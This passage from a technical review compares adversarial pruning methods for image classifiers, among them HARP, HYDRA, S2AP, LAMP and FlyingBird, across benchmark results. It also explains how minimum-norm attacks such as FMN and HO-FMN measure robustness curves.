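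| WRN-28-4 | 90% | 50.52 ± 0.51 | 51.83 ± 0.71 | 50.17 ± 0.35 | 50.40 ± 0.67 |
| WRN-28-4 | 95% | 50.57 ± 0.76 | 51.04 ± 0.58 | 49.22 ± 0.21 | 49.40 ± 0.78 |
| WRN-28-4 | 99% | 44.68 ± 0.82 | 44.93 ± 0.27 | 42.28 ± 0.58 | 42.01 ± 0.64 |

Without S2AP, HARP leads HYDRA everywhere except on WRN-28-4 at 80%, where they are level. The lead grows with sparsity on all three networks.

On VGG16 at 90% sparsity, HARP leads HYDRA by 2.46 points in the S2AP study, whereas HYDRA led by 0.98 in the benchmark. Unequal dense models can't explain this reversal, because HYDRA won in the benchmark despite starting from the weaker dense model. In the S2AP study, HYDRA's dense model had 2.31 points more robust accuracy than in the benchmark, but its pruned network had 0.74 points less. HARP's dense model had the same accuracies in both studies, but its pruned network scored 2.70 points higher in the S2AP study.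 The reversal therefore comes mainly from something that happened during HARP's pruning or fine-tuning.

The results for ResNet18 at 99% sparsity are harder to reconcile. HARP has 42.24% robust accuracy in the S2AP study, but 45.50% in the benchmark and 45.53% in the HARP paper. This table gives robust accuracy, then clean accuracy, from all three sources at that sparsity on CIFAR-10. The HARP paper's figures are for TRADES training.

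| Network and method | HARP paper | 2024 benchmark | S2AP study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP | 45.53 / 77.90 | 45.50 / 83.11 | 42.24 / 80.72 |
| ResNet18, HYDRA | 41.99 / 75.07 | 38.80 / 72.21 | 36.10 / 80.51 |
| VGG16, HARP | 42.65 / 76.91 | 42.02 / 79.42 | 41.38 / 77.85 |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 35.67 / 68.34 | 35.56 / 70.59 | 33.24 / 75.10 |

The 3.29-point gap between the HARP paper and the S2AP study is many times the standard deviation in either paper, which rules out random variation. The main training settings also match. Both papers used TRADES and the same training attack, and both gave HARP 20 epochs of pruning and 100 of fine-tuning. Their dense ResNet18s differ by only 0.12 points in robust accuracy and 0.25 in clean accuracy, so the gap must have arisen after the dense stage.

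In all four rows, the S2AP paper reports higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than the HARP paper. This looks like the effect of a training setting that favours unmodified images over attacked ones. TRADES has such a setting, the weight on its robustness term, which Zhao and Wressnegger set to 6. The S2AP paper doesn't report its values for this weight, the learning rate or weight decay, so the cause is unknown.

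The benchmark's HARP networks also have oddly high clean accuracy. On ResNet18, it is about two points higher than the dense model's at every sparsity, even with 99% of the weights removed. Their robust accuracy is 4.07 points lower than in the S2AP study at 90% sparsity but 3.26 points higher at 99%, so any explanation has to account for both differences. HARP's robust accuracy was nearly constant between 90% and 99% sparsity in the benchmark, one of the most impressive results there, but fell by 7.2 points in the S2AP study.

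HARP beats HYDRA at 99% sparsity in all three sources, by 3.5 to 6.7 points on ResNet18 and by 6.5 to 8.1 points on VGG16. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 at very high sparsity is therefore one of the better-supported differences between adversarial pruning methods.

HARP does not lead on every dataset. On SVHN, the S2AP study found that HYDRA beat HARP at all four sparsities on both ResNet18 and WRN-28-4, while HARP won on VGG16. The HARP paper reports a similar result for ResNet18 with TRADES at 99% sparsity, where HYDRA scored 40.68% and HARP 36.42% under AutoAttack. Under ten-step PGD, HARP appeared to lead by 57.80% to 49.10%, so a weak attack can mislead a comparison even when training is equal.

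HARP is ahead again on ImageNet, by 1.5 to 4.7 points, but the accuracies are doubtful. Piras and colleagues took their dense ResNet50 from Zhao and Wressnegger, who measured 28.79% robust accuracy for it at a budget of 4/255. The S2AP paper lists 36.82% for a network with identical clean accuracy and gives 8/255 as the budget for all its tests. A network's robust accuracy can't rise with a larger budget, so at least one of these details must be wrong.

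### Variation between runs

The benchmark trained each pruned network only once. If two methods have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ between runs, and each has $n$ independent runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{n}}$$

HYDRA's results on ResNet18 vary much more between runs than HARP's. In the S2AP study, HYDRA's standard deviations are between 0.8 and 1.4 points, and HARP's are below 0.5. With one run of each method at 90% sparsity, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 points. HARP's benchmark lead was 2.06 points at 90% sparsity, only one and a half standard errors, and 6.70 points at 99%, nearly five standard errors.

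On VGG16 at 90% sparsity, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.5 points with one run per method. HYDRA's 0.98-point lead in the benchmark could just about be chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the change from that lead to a 2.46-point deficit.

These calculations assume that HARP and HYDRA varied as much in the benchmark as in the S2AP study, and the reported standard deviations may be too small. On SVHN, HYDRA's WRN-28-4 had robust accuracies of 42.95%, 36.29%, 43.99% and 31.24% as sparsity rose from 80% to 99%, with standard deviations all below 0.9 points. Deleting more weights should not cause the rise of almost eight points between the second and third sparsities, so the deviations seem to omit some source of variation. Piras and colleagues don't state how many runs they made or which stages they repeated.

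### What fine-tuning contributes

A pruned network's final robustness depends on its mask and on the training that follows. The S2AP paper also gives robust accuracy right after pruning, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The next table shows how many points of robust accuracy 100 epochs of fine-tuning added on CIFAR-10 for the methods without S2AP.

| Network and method | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
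|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| ResNet18, HYDRA | −1.01 | −0.65 | −2.60 | 0.95 |
| VGG16, HARP | 3.27 | 3.84 | 4.53 | 17.16 |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 4.32 | 4.95 | 8.94 | 12.70 |
| WRN-28-4, HARP | −0.37 | −0.04 | 1.50 | 5.79 |
| WRN-28-4, HYDRA | −0.14 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 7.71 |

Fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of HARP's VGG16 network at 99% sparsity from 24.22% to 41.38%. A method with shorter or less effective fine-tuning could lose more points in this setting than the gap between most of the methods in the benchmark.

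On ResNet18 at lower sparsities, fine-tuning either left robustness unchanged or reduced it. This may be robust overfitting, in which adversarial training keeps improving results on the training images while robust accuracy on new images falls. HYDRA's drop of 2.60 points at 95% sparsity is consistent with this, but it is only about one and a half times the combined standard deviation. Measuring robust accuracy after each epoch would show whether overfitting is the cause. If it is, longer training is not always an advantage, and the choice of which saved network to report could change the ranking.

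The length of the pruning stage seems to matter less. When Sehwag and colleagues varied it from one to 100 epochs for HYDRA on VGG16, five epochs were enough for a large gain, and further epochs added less and less.

*An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning of compressed networks. Adversarial fine-tuning made the networks much more robust, and some became about as robust as networks from full adversarial training, with less computation. If fine-tuning can add that much robustness, a comparison of pruning rules needs identical fine-tuning even more than identical dense models.

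### Does S2AP improve the methods?

Formally, S2AP looks for the scores with the lowest loss after the worst small change to them:

$$s^* \in \arg\min_s \; \max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\|} \; \hat{\mathcal{L}}\big(\theta \odot M(s+z,\,k)\big)$$

Here $s$ holds the scores, $z$ is the change to them, $M$ keeps the top $k$, and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the loss on attacked images. The limit applies to each layer $l$ separately. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the value for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the change to a layer's scores can be at most a thousandth the length of the score vector.

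The first five pruning epochs run as usual. Each later iteration finds $z$ in a single step, scales it down if it exceeds the limit, and removes it after updating the scores. Fine-tuning applies the same idea to the remaining weights through an existing technique, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

Piras and colleagues' table shows that S2AP improves robustness in 23 of 24 CIFAR-10 cases, with a maximum gain of 1.31 points and an average of 0.7. The exception is HYDRA on WRN-28-4 at 99% sparsity. However, they write that S2AP improves robustness in every case, by up to two points. Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points, from 80.54% to 78.64%, for HARP's VGG16 at 90% sparsity, although they describe any such losses as below 0.3 points.

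HARP's gain of 0.87 points on ResNet18 at 90% is about twice the combined standard deviation, $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$. HYDRA's gain of 0.51 points there is less than a third of its combined standard deviation and could easily be chance. The gain exceeds the combined standard deviation in only ten of the 24 cases. But 23 gains in 24 cases would be very unlikely if S2AP had no effect, even allowing for the fact that cases share dense models, so the full procedure probably brings a small improvement.

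It is less clear that S2AP's gain comes from its better search for a mask. Only the S2AP networks were fine-tuned with AWP, which is itself a technique for making networks more robust. On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, S2AP raised HARP's robust accuracy before fine-tuning by 0.18 points, from 49.42% to 49.60%, with standard deviations above 0.7. The other 0.69 points of the final gain appeared during fine-tuning. At 95% sparsity, S2AP was 0.61 points worse than the original HARP before fine-tuning but 1.21 points better after it.

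S2AP seems to find better masks for VGG16 at high sparsity. At 99% sparsity, it raised HARP's robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.22% to 36.41%, far more than the spread between runs, but fine-tuning reduced the lead from 12 points to 0.66. Fine-tuning the original masks with AWP and S2AP's masks without AWP would separate the effect of the masks from that of AWP.

S2AP's gains also do not closely follow the mask stability it is meant to provide. On VGG16, the original methods often had more stable masks, especially at lower sparsities, but S2AP scored higher at all four sparsities.

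The choice of $\gamma$ may also favour S2AP. Piras and colleagues tried six values at 90% sparsity for each combination of network and dataset, and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. They don't mention using separate validation images, whereas Sehwag and colleagues set aside a tenth of HYDRA's training images for tuning. Suppose all six values work equally well and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.74 points, as they did for HARP with S2AP's masks on ResNet18 at this sparsity. The best of six would then look about 0.9 points better than average. Rerunning the chosen value with new random seeds would remove this advantage, but it's unclear from the paper whether they did this.

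S2AP also takes more computation for the same number of epochs. Without the five ordinary epochs at the start, pruning ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.96 hours with S2AP instead of 3.27, an increase of 21%. The paper gives 17.42% because it divides by the longer time. AWP also adds computation to fine-tuning, which the reported times don't cover.

Even with these advantages, HARP with S2AP reached 42.98% on ResNet18 at 99%, the highest sparsity, about 2.5 points less than HARP alone reached with the same loss in Zhao and Wressnegger's paper. The unexplained difference in results between the two training set-ups is larger than any gain from S2AP on CIFAR-10.

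## Can simple magnitude pruning match the specialised methods?

The simplest form of adversarial pruning is to train a dense network adversarially, delete the weights with the smallest absolute values, and fine-tune the rest adversarially. Choosing the weights only requires sorting them, so almost all the computation goes into training, which most specialised methods also need. According to the HYDRA paper, *Towards compact and robust deep neural networks* (Sehwag et al., 2019) had already shown that this recipe preserves some robustness. The recipe is one of the 26 methods in the survey.

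A specialised method is worth its extra complexity only if it beats simple magnitude pruning. Seventeen of the 26 methods either learn importance scores or reshape the weights before deleting the smallest. Piras and colleagues found it "quite rare" for papers on such methods to include a comparison with a simple rule, though they don't give a count. Gale and colleagues reported in 2019 that, in ordinary pruning, carefully tuned magnitude pruning did as well as more complicated methods, or better.

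### Why a small weight can matter

The magnitude rule has a mathematical justification, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, set out (this is a different team from the one behind MAD). Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and a mask $M$ deletes some of the weights. Over all inputs of length at most 1, the largest change in the layer's output satisfies

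$$\sup_{\|\xi\|_2 \le 1} \|W\xi - (M \odot W)\xi\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (1-M_{ij})\,W_{ij}^2}$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights, so deleting the smallest weights makes it as small as possible.

The bound doesn't depend on which inputs the layer receives or which way an attack would push them. Suppose a network is right whenever the output of a single unit is positive. If the unit has weights 0.9 and 0.2 and inputs 0.1 and 1, its output is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.29$. An attack that can move each input by up to 0.2 lowers this by at most $0.2 \times (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.22$, so the output stays positive.

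If we delete one weight, the magnitude rule chooses 0.2, which leaves an output of 0.09. The attack can lower that by 0.18, which makes it negative, so the network fails. Deleting 0.9 instead leaves an output of 0.20, which the attack can lower by only 0.04, so the network still works. The output for the unmodified input is positive either way, so a test of clean accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

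Adversarial training makes such cases less common, because it tends to shrink weights that help the attacker more than the classifier, like the 0.9. The magnitudes in a robust network therefore already contain some information about attacks, but how much they leave out has to be tested by experiment.

Sehwag and colleagues compared the weights that HYDRA and magnitude pruning keep in a VGG16 at 99% sparsity. Both methods deleted the smallest weights, but HYDRA kept some fairly small ones and deleted larger ones instead. HYDRA's scores start out proportional to the weights, so these differences come from its search. With only a few training images, the search hardly improved on magnitude pruning, and clear gains began at about 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

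Part of magnitude pruning's weakness is unrelated to attacks. When Sehwag and colleagues used ordinary training for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, HYDRA still had higher clean accuracy than magnitude pruning, with 94.6% versus 93.2% at 95% sparsity and 90.4% versus 86.1% at 99%.

### How much to delete from each layer

The magnitude rule ranks the weights within a layer but doesn't determine how many to remove from each layer. The simplest choice is to delete the same percentage from every layer, which leaves small layers with very few weights at high sparsity. Another is to delete every weight whose magnitude is below a single global threshold. This removes more from layers whose weights are all small, and it can delete an entire layer, which disconnects the input from the output in a network without bypass connections.

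Layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP), the method of Lee and colleagues, judges each weight relative to its own layer. It sorts the layer's weights from smallest to largest and gives the weight in position $u$ the score

$$\mathrm{score}(u; W) = \frac{W[u]^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} W[v]^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of the squares of that weight and all larger weights in the layer, which are the weights still present when that weight is considered for deletion. LAMP then deletes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network until it reaches the target sparsity.

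Suppose a network has one layer with weights 1 and 3 and another with weights 0.1 and 0.2, and pruning must remove half of the four.

| Layer | Weight | LAMP score | Global threshold | LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 | keeps | deletes |
| first | 3 | 9 / 9 = 1 | keeps | keeps |
| second | 0.1 | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2 | deletes | deletes |
| second | 0.2 | 0.04 / 0.04 = 1 | deletes | keeps |

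The global threshold deletes the whole second layer. LAMP deletes the weights 1 and 0.1 instead, because the largest weight in any layer always scores 1, the highest possible score, so each layer keeps at least one weight. Within a layer, LAMP deletes smaller weights before larger ones, so it is still magnitude pruning and differs from the global threshold only in how it divides the deletions between layers.

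Deleting half of each layer would give the same result here, but the two rules give different results when layers differ in size. If one layer has 10 weights and another has 100, all equal in magnitude, the scores start at 1/10 in the small layer and 1/100 in the large one. To remove 90 weights, LAMP takes all of them from the large layer, leaving 10 in each. Equal sparsity would leave about two in the small layer and 18 in the large one.

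Lee and colleagues derive the score from a bound on the whole network's output. For a fully connected network $f$ with $d$ layers, pruning only layer $i$, from $W^{(i)}$ to $\widetilde W^{(i)}$, gives a pruned network $\tilde f$ with

$$\sup_{\|x\|_2 \le 1} \|f(x) - \tilde f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W^{(i)} - \widetilde W^{(i)}\|_F}{\|W^{(i)}\|_F}\; \prod_{j=1}^{d} \|W^{(j)}\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The product is the same whichever layer loses a weight, so only the fraction matters, and for a single deleted weight its square is the LAMP score. The bound covers attacked images as well as clean ones, since it holds for every input of limited length. In principle, a pruned network that stays close enough to a robust one is robust too. But with 90% or more of the weights gone the bound is probably far too loose to guarantee anything, and fine-tuning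 changes the weights again anyway.

Lee and colleagues tested LAMP only with ordinary training and measured only clean accuracy. It beat both equal sparsity across layers and a global threshold on every network and dataset in their main comparison. In a VGG16 with 3.52% of its weights left, LAMP kept about 79% of the first layer's weights and 62% of the last layer's, whereas a global threshold quickly emptied the first layer.

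LAMP also depends much less on gradual pruning than equal-sparsity pruning does. With 1.15% of VGG16's weights left, alternating rounds of pruning and retraining gave higher accuracy than pruning in one step, by 1.09 points for LAMP and 41.62 points for equal-sparsity pruning. A single-step test at very high sparsity may therefore understate how accurate equal-sparsity magnitude pruning can be.

### The baseline on CIFAR-10

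Piras and colleagues ran magnitude pruning on the two CIFAR-10 networks in their benchmark, with and without LAMP. They don't say how the plain version divided the deletions between layers, but since they contrast it with LAMP's unequal division, it presumably removed an equal share from each layer. The table gives each version's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result among the ten specialised methods, and how many of the ten each version beat.

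| Network | Sparsity | Plain | LAMP | Best specialised method | Beaten by plain | Beaten by LAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 | 46.49 (FlyingBird) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet18 | 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 | 46.10 (FlyingBird) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet18 | 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 | 45.50 (HARP) | 3 | 5 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 | 43.95 (FlyingBird) | 2 | 5 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 | 44.47 (FlyingBird) | 2 | 2 |
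| VGG16 | 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 | 42.02 (HARP) | 3 | 5 |

LAMP wins 23 of the 60 comparisons and plain magnitude pruning wins 12. LAMP trails the best method by about 4 points at 90% sparsity, 6 to 7 at 95% and 9 at 99%. Its robust accuracy averages 38.4% over the six settings, which would place it seventh of eleven, just below RADMM (38.9%) and above Li20 (36.8%). Plain magnitude pruning averages 33.8%, ahead of only PwoA and RST.

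Piras and colleagues' conclusion that simple methods can often surpass complex ones holds for the weaker half of the complex methods, but LAMP did not beat FlyingBird, HARP, HYDRA or RobustBird in any of the six settings.

The count also overstates how well the simple methods do, because 11 of LAMP's 23 wins and eight of plain magnitude pruning's 12 are against MAD and RST, the two methods that Piras and colleagues could not reproduce. Without those two, LAMP wins 12 of 48 comparisons: five against Li20, four against PwoA, two against RADMM and one against TwinRep. Plain magnitude pruning wins only four, all against PwoA.

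Many of the comparisons are also close. LAMP won seven of them by less than a point and lost six by less than a point, including a loss to RobustBird by 0.10 on ResNet18 at 99% sparsity. Depending on how these close results fell, its total wins could be anywhere from 16 to 29. Its deficit against the leaders is much too large for such small differences to explain.

Piras and colleagues also asked whether magnitude pruning that varies by layer could beat complex criteria that prune every layer equally. Four of the ten methods use such criteria, and LAMP won 12 of its 24 comparisons with them, including six against RST. HYDRA, the strongest of the four, beat LAMP every time, by 1.2 to 4.8 points. Learned scores therefore seem to help more than LAMP's better division of pruning between layers, provided that both methods had comparable training.

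It is unclear whether they did, because Piras and colleagues do not report the magnitude-pruning runs' starting dense models, number of fine-tuning epochs or clean accuracies. The dense ResNet18s elsewhere in the benchmark have robust accuracies between 43.50% and 49.48%, so LAMP's 42.19% at 90% sparsity could mean that pruning lowered robust accuracy by about one point or by about seven. For VGG16, the drop could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5 points. The comparison between LAMP and the plain version is safer if, as seems likely, both used the same starting network and training.

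### HYDRA's own comparison

The HYDRA paper is one of the few that include the baseline, and it controls the training better. Sehwag and colleagues pruned the same dense networks with HYDRA and with magnitude pruning, removing the same share of every layer and fine-tuning for 100 epochs with both methods. HYDRA had another 20 epochs for its search, about a tenth more training overall. Each cell below gives robust accuracy under PGD for magnitude pruning, then for HYDRA. The budget is 8/255 for the first four rows and 4/255 for ImageNet.

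| Dataset and network | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 47.7 / 49.5 | 45.2 / 48.7 | 34.1 / 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | 53.8 / 55.2 | 48.8 / 54.2 | 36.1 / 47.3 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 51.5 / 52.4 | 50.4 / 51.7 | 29.0 / 46.8 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-4 | 59.4 / 62.8 | 53.4 / 59.8 | 45.3 / 52.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | – | 19.6 / 21.4 | 9.8 / 13.0 |

HYDRA wins all 14 comparisons. Its lead is at most 3.4 points at 90% sparsity but reaches 17.8 points at 99%. PGD overstates all of these accuracies, but an error of a few points could reverse only the smaller leads.

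The runs with random initial scores show the same dependence on sparsity. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a search that started from random scores, with no information about the weights' magnitudes, did worse than plain magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. At 99% it did better, with 36.4% to 36.8% robust accuracy against 34.1% for magnitude pruning. Magnitude is evidently a useful guide to which weights to keep at 90% sparsity but a much poorer one at 99%.

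Gradual pruning did not substantially improve the baseline on ImageNet. Twenty rounds of magnitude pruning raised robust accuracy from 19.6% to 19.9% at 95% sparsity and lowered it from 9.8% to 8.4% at 99%. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found a 41.62-point gain for equal sparsity, but they used a different dataset and network and did not test against attacks.

Sehwag and colleagues also tried two kinds of training that aim at provable robustness, CROWN-IBP and MixTrain. With CROWN-IBP, magnitude pruning came within half a point of HYDRA in seven of the eight comparisons at 90% and 95% sparsity, and beat it in one of them. With MixTrain, magnitude pruning trailed HYDRA by up to 34.1 points. Where the gap was largest, the magnitude-pruned network's accuracy had collapsed to 19.6% with or without an attack.

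Neither magnitude pruning nor HYDRA works well for removing whole filters. With half of VGG16's filters removed, robust accuracy was 34.7% with magnitude pruning and 38.0% with HYDRA. With 90% removed, both were below 17%. The 2024 benchmark has no magnitude baseline for filters, so it can't show how much of TwinRep's success at filter pruning is due to its method.

### Was the benchmark's baseline undertrained?

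HYDRA's lead over plain magnitude pruning is much larger in the benchmark than in its own paper, except at 99% sparsity. The figures below are for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity | HYDRA's lead in its own paper, PGD | HYDRA's lead in the benchmark, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 10.1 |
| 99% | 7.6 | 8.0 |

The HYDRA paper reports a smaller advantage for its method over magnitude pruning than the independent benchmark does, which would be surprising unless the conditions were different. The attacks differed, but to explain the gap, the HYDRA paper's attack would have to overstate the magnitude-pruned network's robustness by six or seven points more than HYDRA's. That is unlikely for two networks from the same kind of adversarial training. The HYDRA paper also used 500,000 additional training images, which may have helped the magnitude-pruned network recover during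 fine-tuning. A weaker dense model or shorter fine-tuning for the benchmark's baseline would also explain the gap.

Subtracting HYDRA's published lead over magnitude pruning from its benchmark result gives a rough estimate of magnitude pruning's accuracy with matched training: $43.81 - 1.8 = 42.0$ at 90% sparsity, 39.1 at 95% and 28.0 at 99%. The benchmark measured 35.5, 32.5 and 27.5. At the estimated accuracies, magnitude pruning on VGG16 would beat seven of the ten specialised methods at 90% sparsity and five at 95%, instead of two at each. At 99% it would beat three, the same as with the measured accuracies.

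The estimate assumes that HYDRA's lead stays the same without the additional images and under a stronger attack, which nobody has tested. But plain magnitude pruning's estimated result is above the benchmark's LAMP result at both 90% and 95%, so the baseline's training may matter as much as how it divides the deletions among layers. LAMP might well improve with the same training too. At 99%, plain magnitude pruning is far behind in both comparisons.

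### The leader also deletes the smallest weights

A method can prune by magnitude and still have the highest robust accuracy, as FlyingBird does in four of the six settings. Robust accuracy varies among methods that use this criterion. On ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, it is 30.04% for plain magnitude pruning, 36.98% for LAMP and 42.02% for FlyingBird.

Weight magnitude is the most common pruning criterion. In the taxonomy of Piras and colleagues, seven of the 26 methods delete the smallest weights directly, and six more do so after reshaping the weights with regularisation or constrained optimisation. In the benchmark, six of the ten methods end by deleting the smallest weights: FlyingBird, RobustBird, TwinRep, RADMM, Li20 and PwoA. Their average robust accuracies range from 31.3% to 43.9%. The other four methods use learned scores or saliency, and their averages range from 18.7% for RST to 43.8%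 for HARP. The two ranges overlap, so the criterion alone is a weak guide to how a method will rank.

Unlike LAMP, FlyingBird prunes gradually and restores some of the weights it deleted. This makes magnitude a less risky criterion, because a wrong deletion can be reversed. FlyingBird uses gradients to choose which weights to restore, so the mask doesn't depend on magnitude alone. A restored weight stays only if training makes it large enough before the next round of deletions.

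A magnitude rule can also beat LAMP without regrowth. RobustBird never restores a pruned weight, yet it beats LAMP in all six settings, by 0.1 to 4.7 points. The gap has no single clear cause, because RobustBird trains its sparse network from the start, whereas LAMP prunes a network that is already trained.

Unequal layer-wise sparsity probably explains only part of FlyingBird's lead. LAMP also prunes some layers more than others, yet it scores 3.8 to 7.4 points lower than FlyingBird, so much of the gap probably comes from regrowth, gradual pruning or better training.

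Running FlyingBird with random regrowth would show whether the gradient information matters, and turning regrowth off while keeping the gradual schedule would show whether regrowth matters at all. LAMP would be the natural baseline for both experiments because it needs no more computation than a sort and corrects the most obvious flaw of equal-sparsity pruning.

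## What does robustness at a single perturbation size hide?

The benchmark ranks every method at a budget of 8/255, but two networks that tie at this budget can differ widely at others.

Suppose two networks, A and B, classify the same five images. The table gives each image's minimum distance for each network, in units of 1/255. This is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, so an image it gets wrong without any change has a distance of 0.

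| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 20 |

An attack with a budget of 8 can succeed only on images with a distance of 8 or less. Robust accuracy at a budget $\epsilon$ is therefore the share of images whose distance $d_i$ is larger than that budget:

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[d_i > \epsilon]$$

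| Budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. It starts at clean accuracy and never rises. A and B tie at 8/255, but A is twice as accurate as B at 4/255, and at 12/255 B gets two images right while A gets none.

### How one attack measures the whole curve

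PGD and AutoAttack work within a fixed budget, so each run gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the distances themselves:

$$\delta^* \in \arg\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(x+\delta) = z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x+\delta) < 0$$

The changed image must also have valid pixel values. $L$ is the Carlini–Wagner loss with its sign reversed, so it is negative when the network misclassifies the image. One run gives a distance for every image, and the fraction of images whose distance exceeds a given budget is the robust accuracy at that budget. Like other attacks, this one can miss a smaller change that also fools the network, so the whole curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

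Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). For each image, it keeps a current change $\delta$ and a current limit $\epsilon$ on its size. Each iteration first adjusts the limit, in one of three ways:

- If no change has fooled the network yet, FMN estimates the distance to the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches to another class. It treats $L$ as a straight line and sets $\epsilon = \|\delta\|_\infty + L/\|\nabla L\|_1$.
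- If an earlier change fooled the network but the current one doesn't, the limit is probably slightly too tight, and FMN multiplies it by $1+\gamma$.
- If the current change fools the network, FMN saves it if it is the smallest so far. It then multiplies the limit by $1-\gamma$, or lowers it to the size of the smallest successful change if that is smaller still.

FMN then moves $\delta$ a step in the direction that lowers $L$ and clips the result to the new limit.

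Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the unmodified image has $L = 0.6$, and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 15. The first limit is then $0.6/15 = 0.04$, or about 10.2/255. If a later change succeeds at a limit of 10/255 and $\gamma$ is 0.05, the next limit is 9.5/255. If the attack then fails at that limit, the limit rises to about 9.98/255.

These swings around the boundary shrink as the run goes on, because $\gamma$ decreases from $\gamma_0$ to $\gamma_K$ over $K$ iterations:

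$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right)$$

On three robust CIFAR-10 networks, FMN took only 14 to 22 queries to get within 10% of the median distance it found after 1,000. But a 10% error matters when accuracy falls steeply as the perturbation budget grows. HARP's networks in the benchmark lose almost five points of accuracy per 1/255 on average between budgets of 0 and 8/255, so distances 10% too large would overstate their robust accuracy at 8/255 by nearly four points. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that under the L-infinity norm FMN only matches other minimum-norm attacks, particularly on robust networks.

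### What tuning adds

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made the attack's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable and tuned their settings separately for each network. They tuned only the part of the attack that updates the perturbation $\delta$. The other part adjusts a single number, according to *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method.

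HO-FMN searches for the settings that give the smallest median distance, the perturbation size that is enough to fool the network on half the images. It first tries eight settings spread across the permitted range. It then runs 24 more trials guided by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Some of these trials refine settings that already work well, and others explore settings for which the predictions are uncertain.

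Mura and colleagues tested the FMN attack with 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. Gradient descent with the DLR loss and a cosine schedule came first most often, and Piras and colleagues later used it in the benchmark. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.1 to 3.9 points lower under this version than under the original FMN. It also beat the better of two APGD versions on six of the nine networks, by up to 1.4 points, and lost by at most 0.2 points on the others. On the only ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 63.5% under the original FMN, 61.0% under APGD and 59.6% under the tuned FMN.

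They did not compare HO-FMN with the full AutoAttack ensemble, because AutoAttack combines four attacks and HO-FMN is only one. They also ran APGD without its usual random start. At 8/255, the robust accuracy measured with HO-FMN should therefore be close to AutoAttack's but may be slightly higher.

Getting the same distances from APGD requires running it repeatedly, halving the range of possible budgets each time. On one batch of 128 images, five such runs took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a median distance of 0.054, while HO-FMN took about 5 seconds and found 0.053. The HO-FMN time excludes tuning, which took about 263 seconds for one combination. At these speeds, HO-FMN becomes faster overall after about 20 batches, or 2,500 images.

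### The order changes with the budget

For the benchmark, Piras and colleagues tuned the attack for each pruned network on 2,048 images and ran it on the rest. They plotted robustness curves on CIFAR-10 for HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird, after pruning individual weights to 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. HARP was the most robust at small perturbation sizes and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the size at which it has the highest average in the benchmark.

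The AutoAttack results broadly agree with these curves. HARP has the highest clean accuracy, which is the curve's value at a budget of 0. FlyingBird leads at 8/255 except at 99% sparsity, where HARP leads. If the two attacks agree, FlyingBird's window can't include 8/255 at that sparsity. The survey doesn't list HO-FMN accuracies beside AutoAttack's, so this check covers only the order of the methods.

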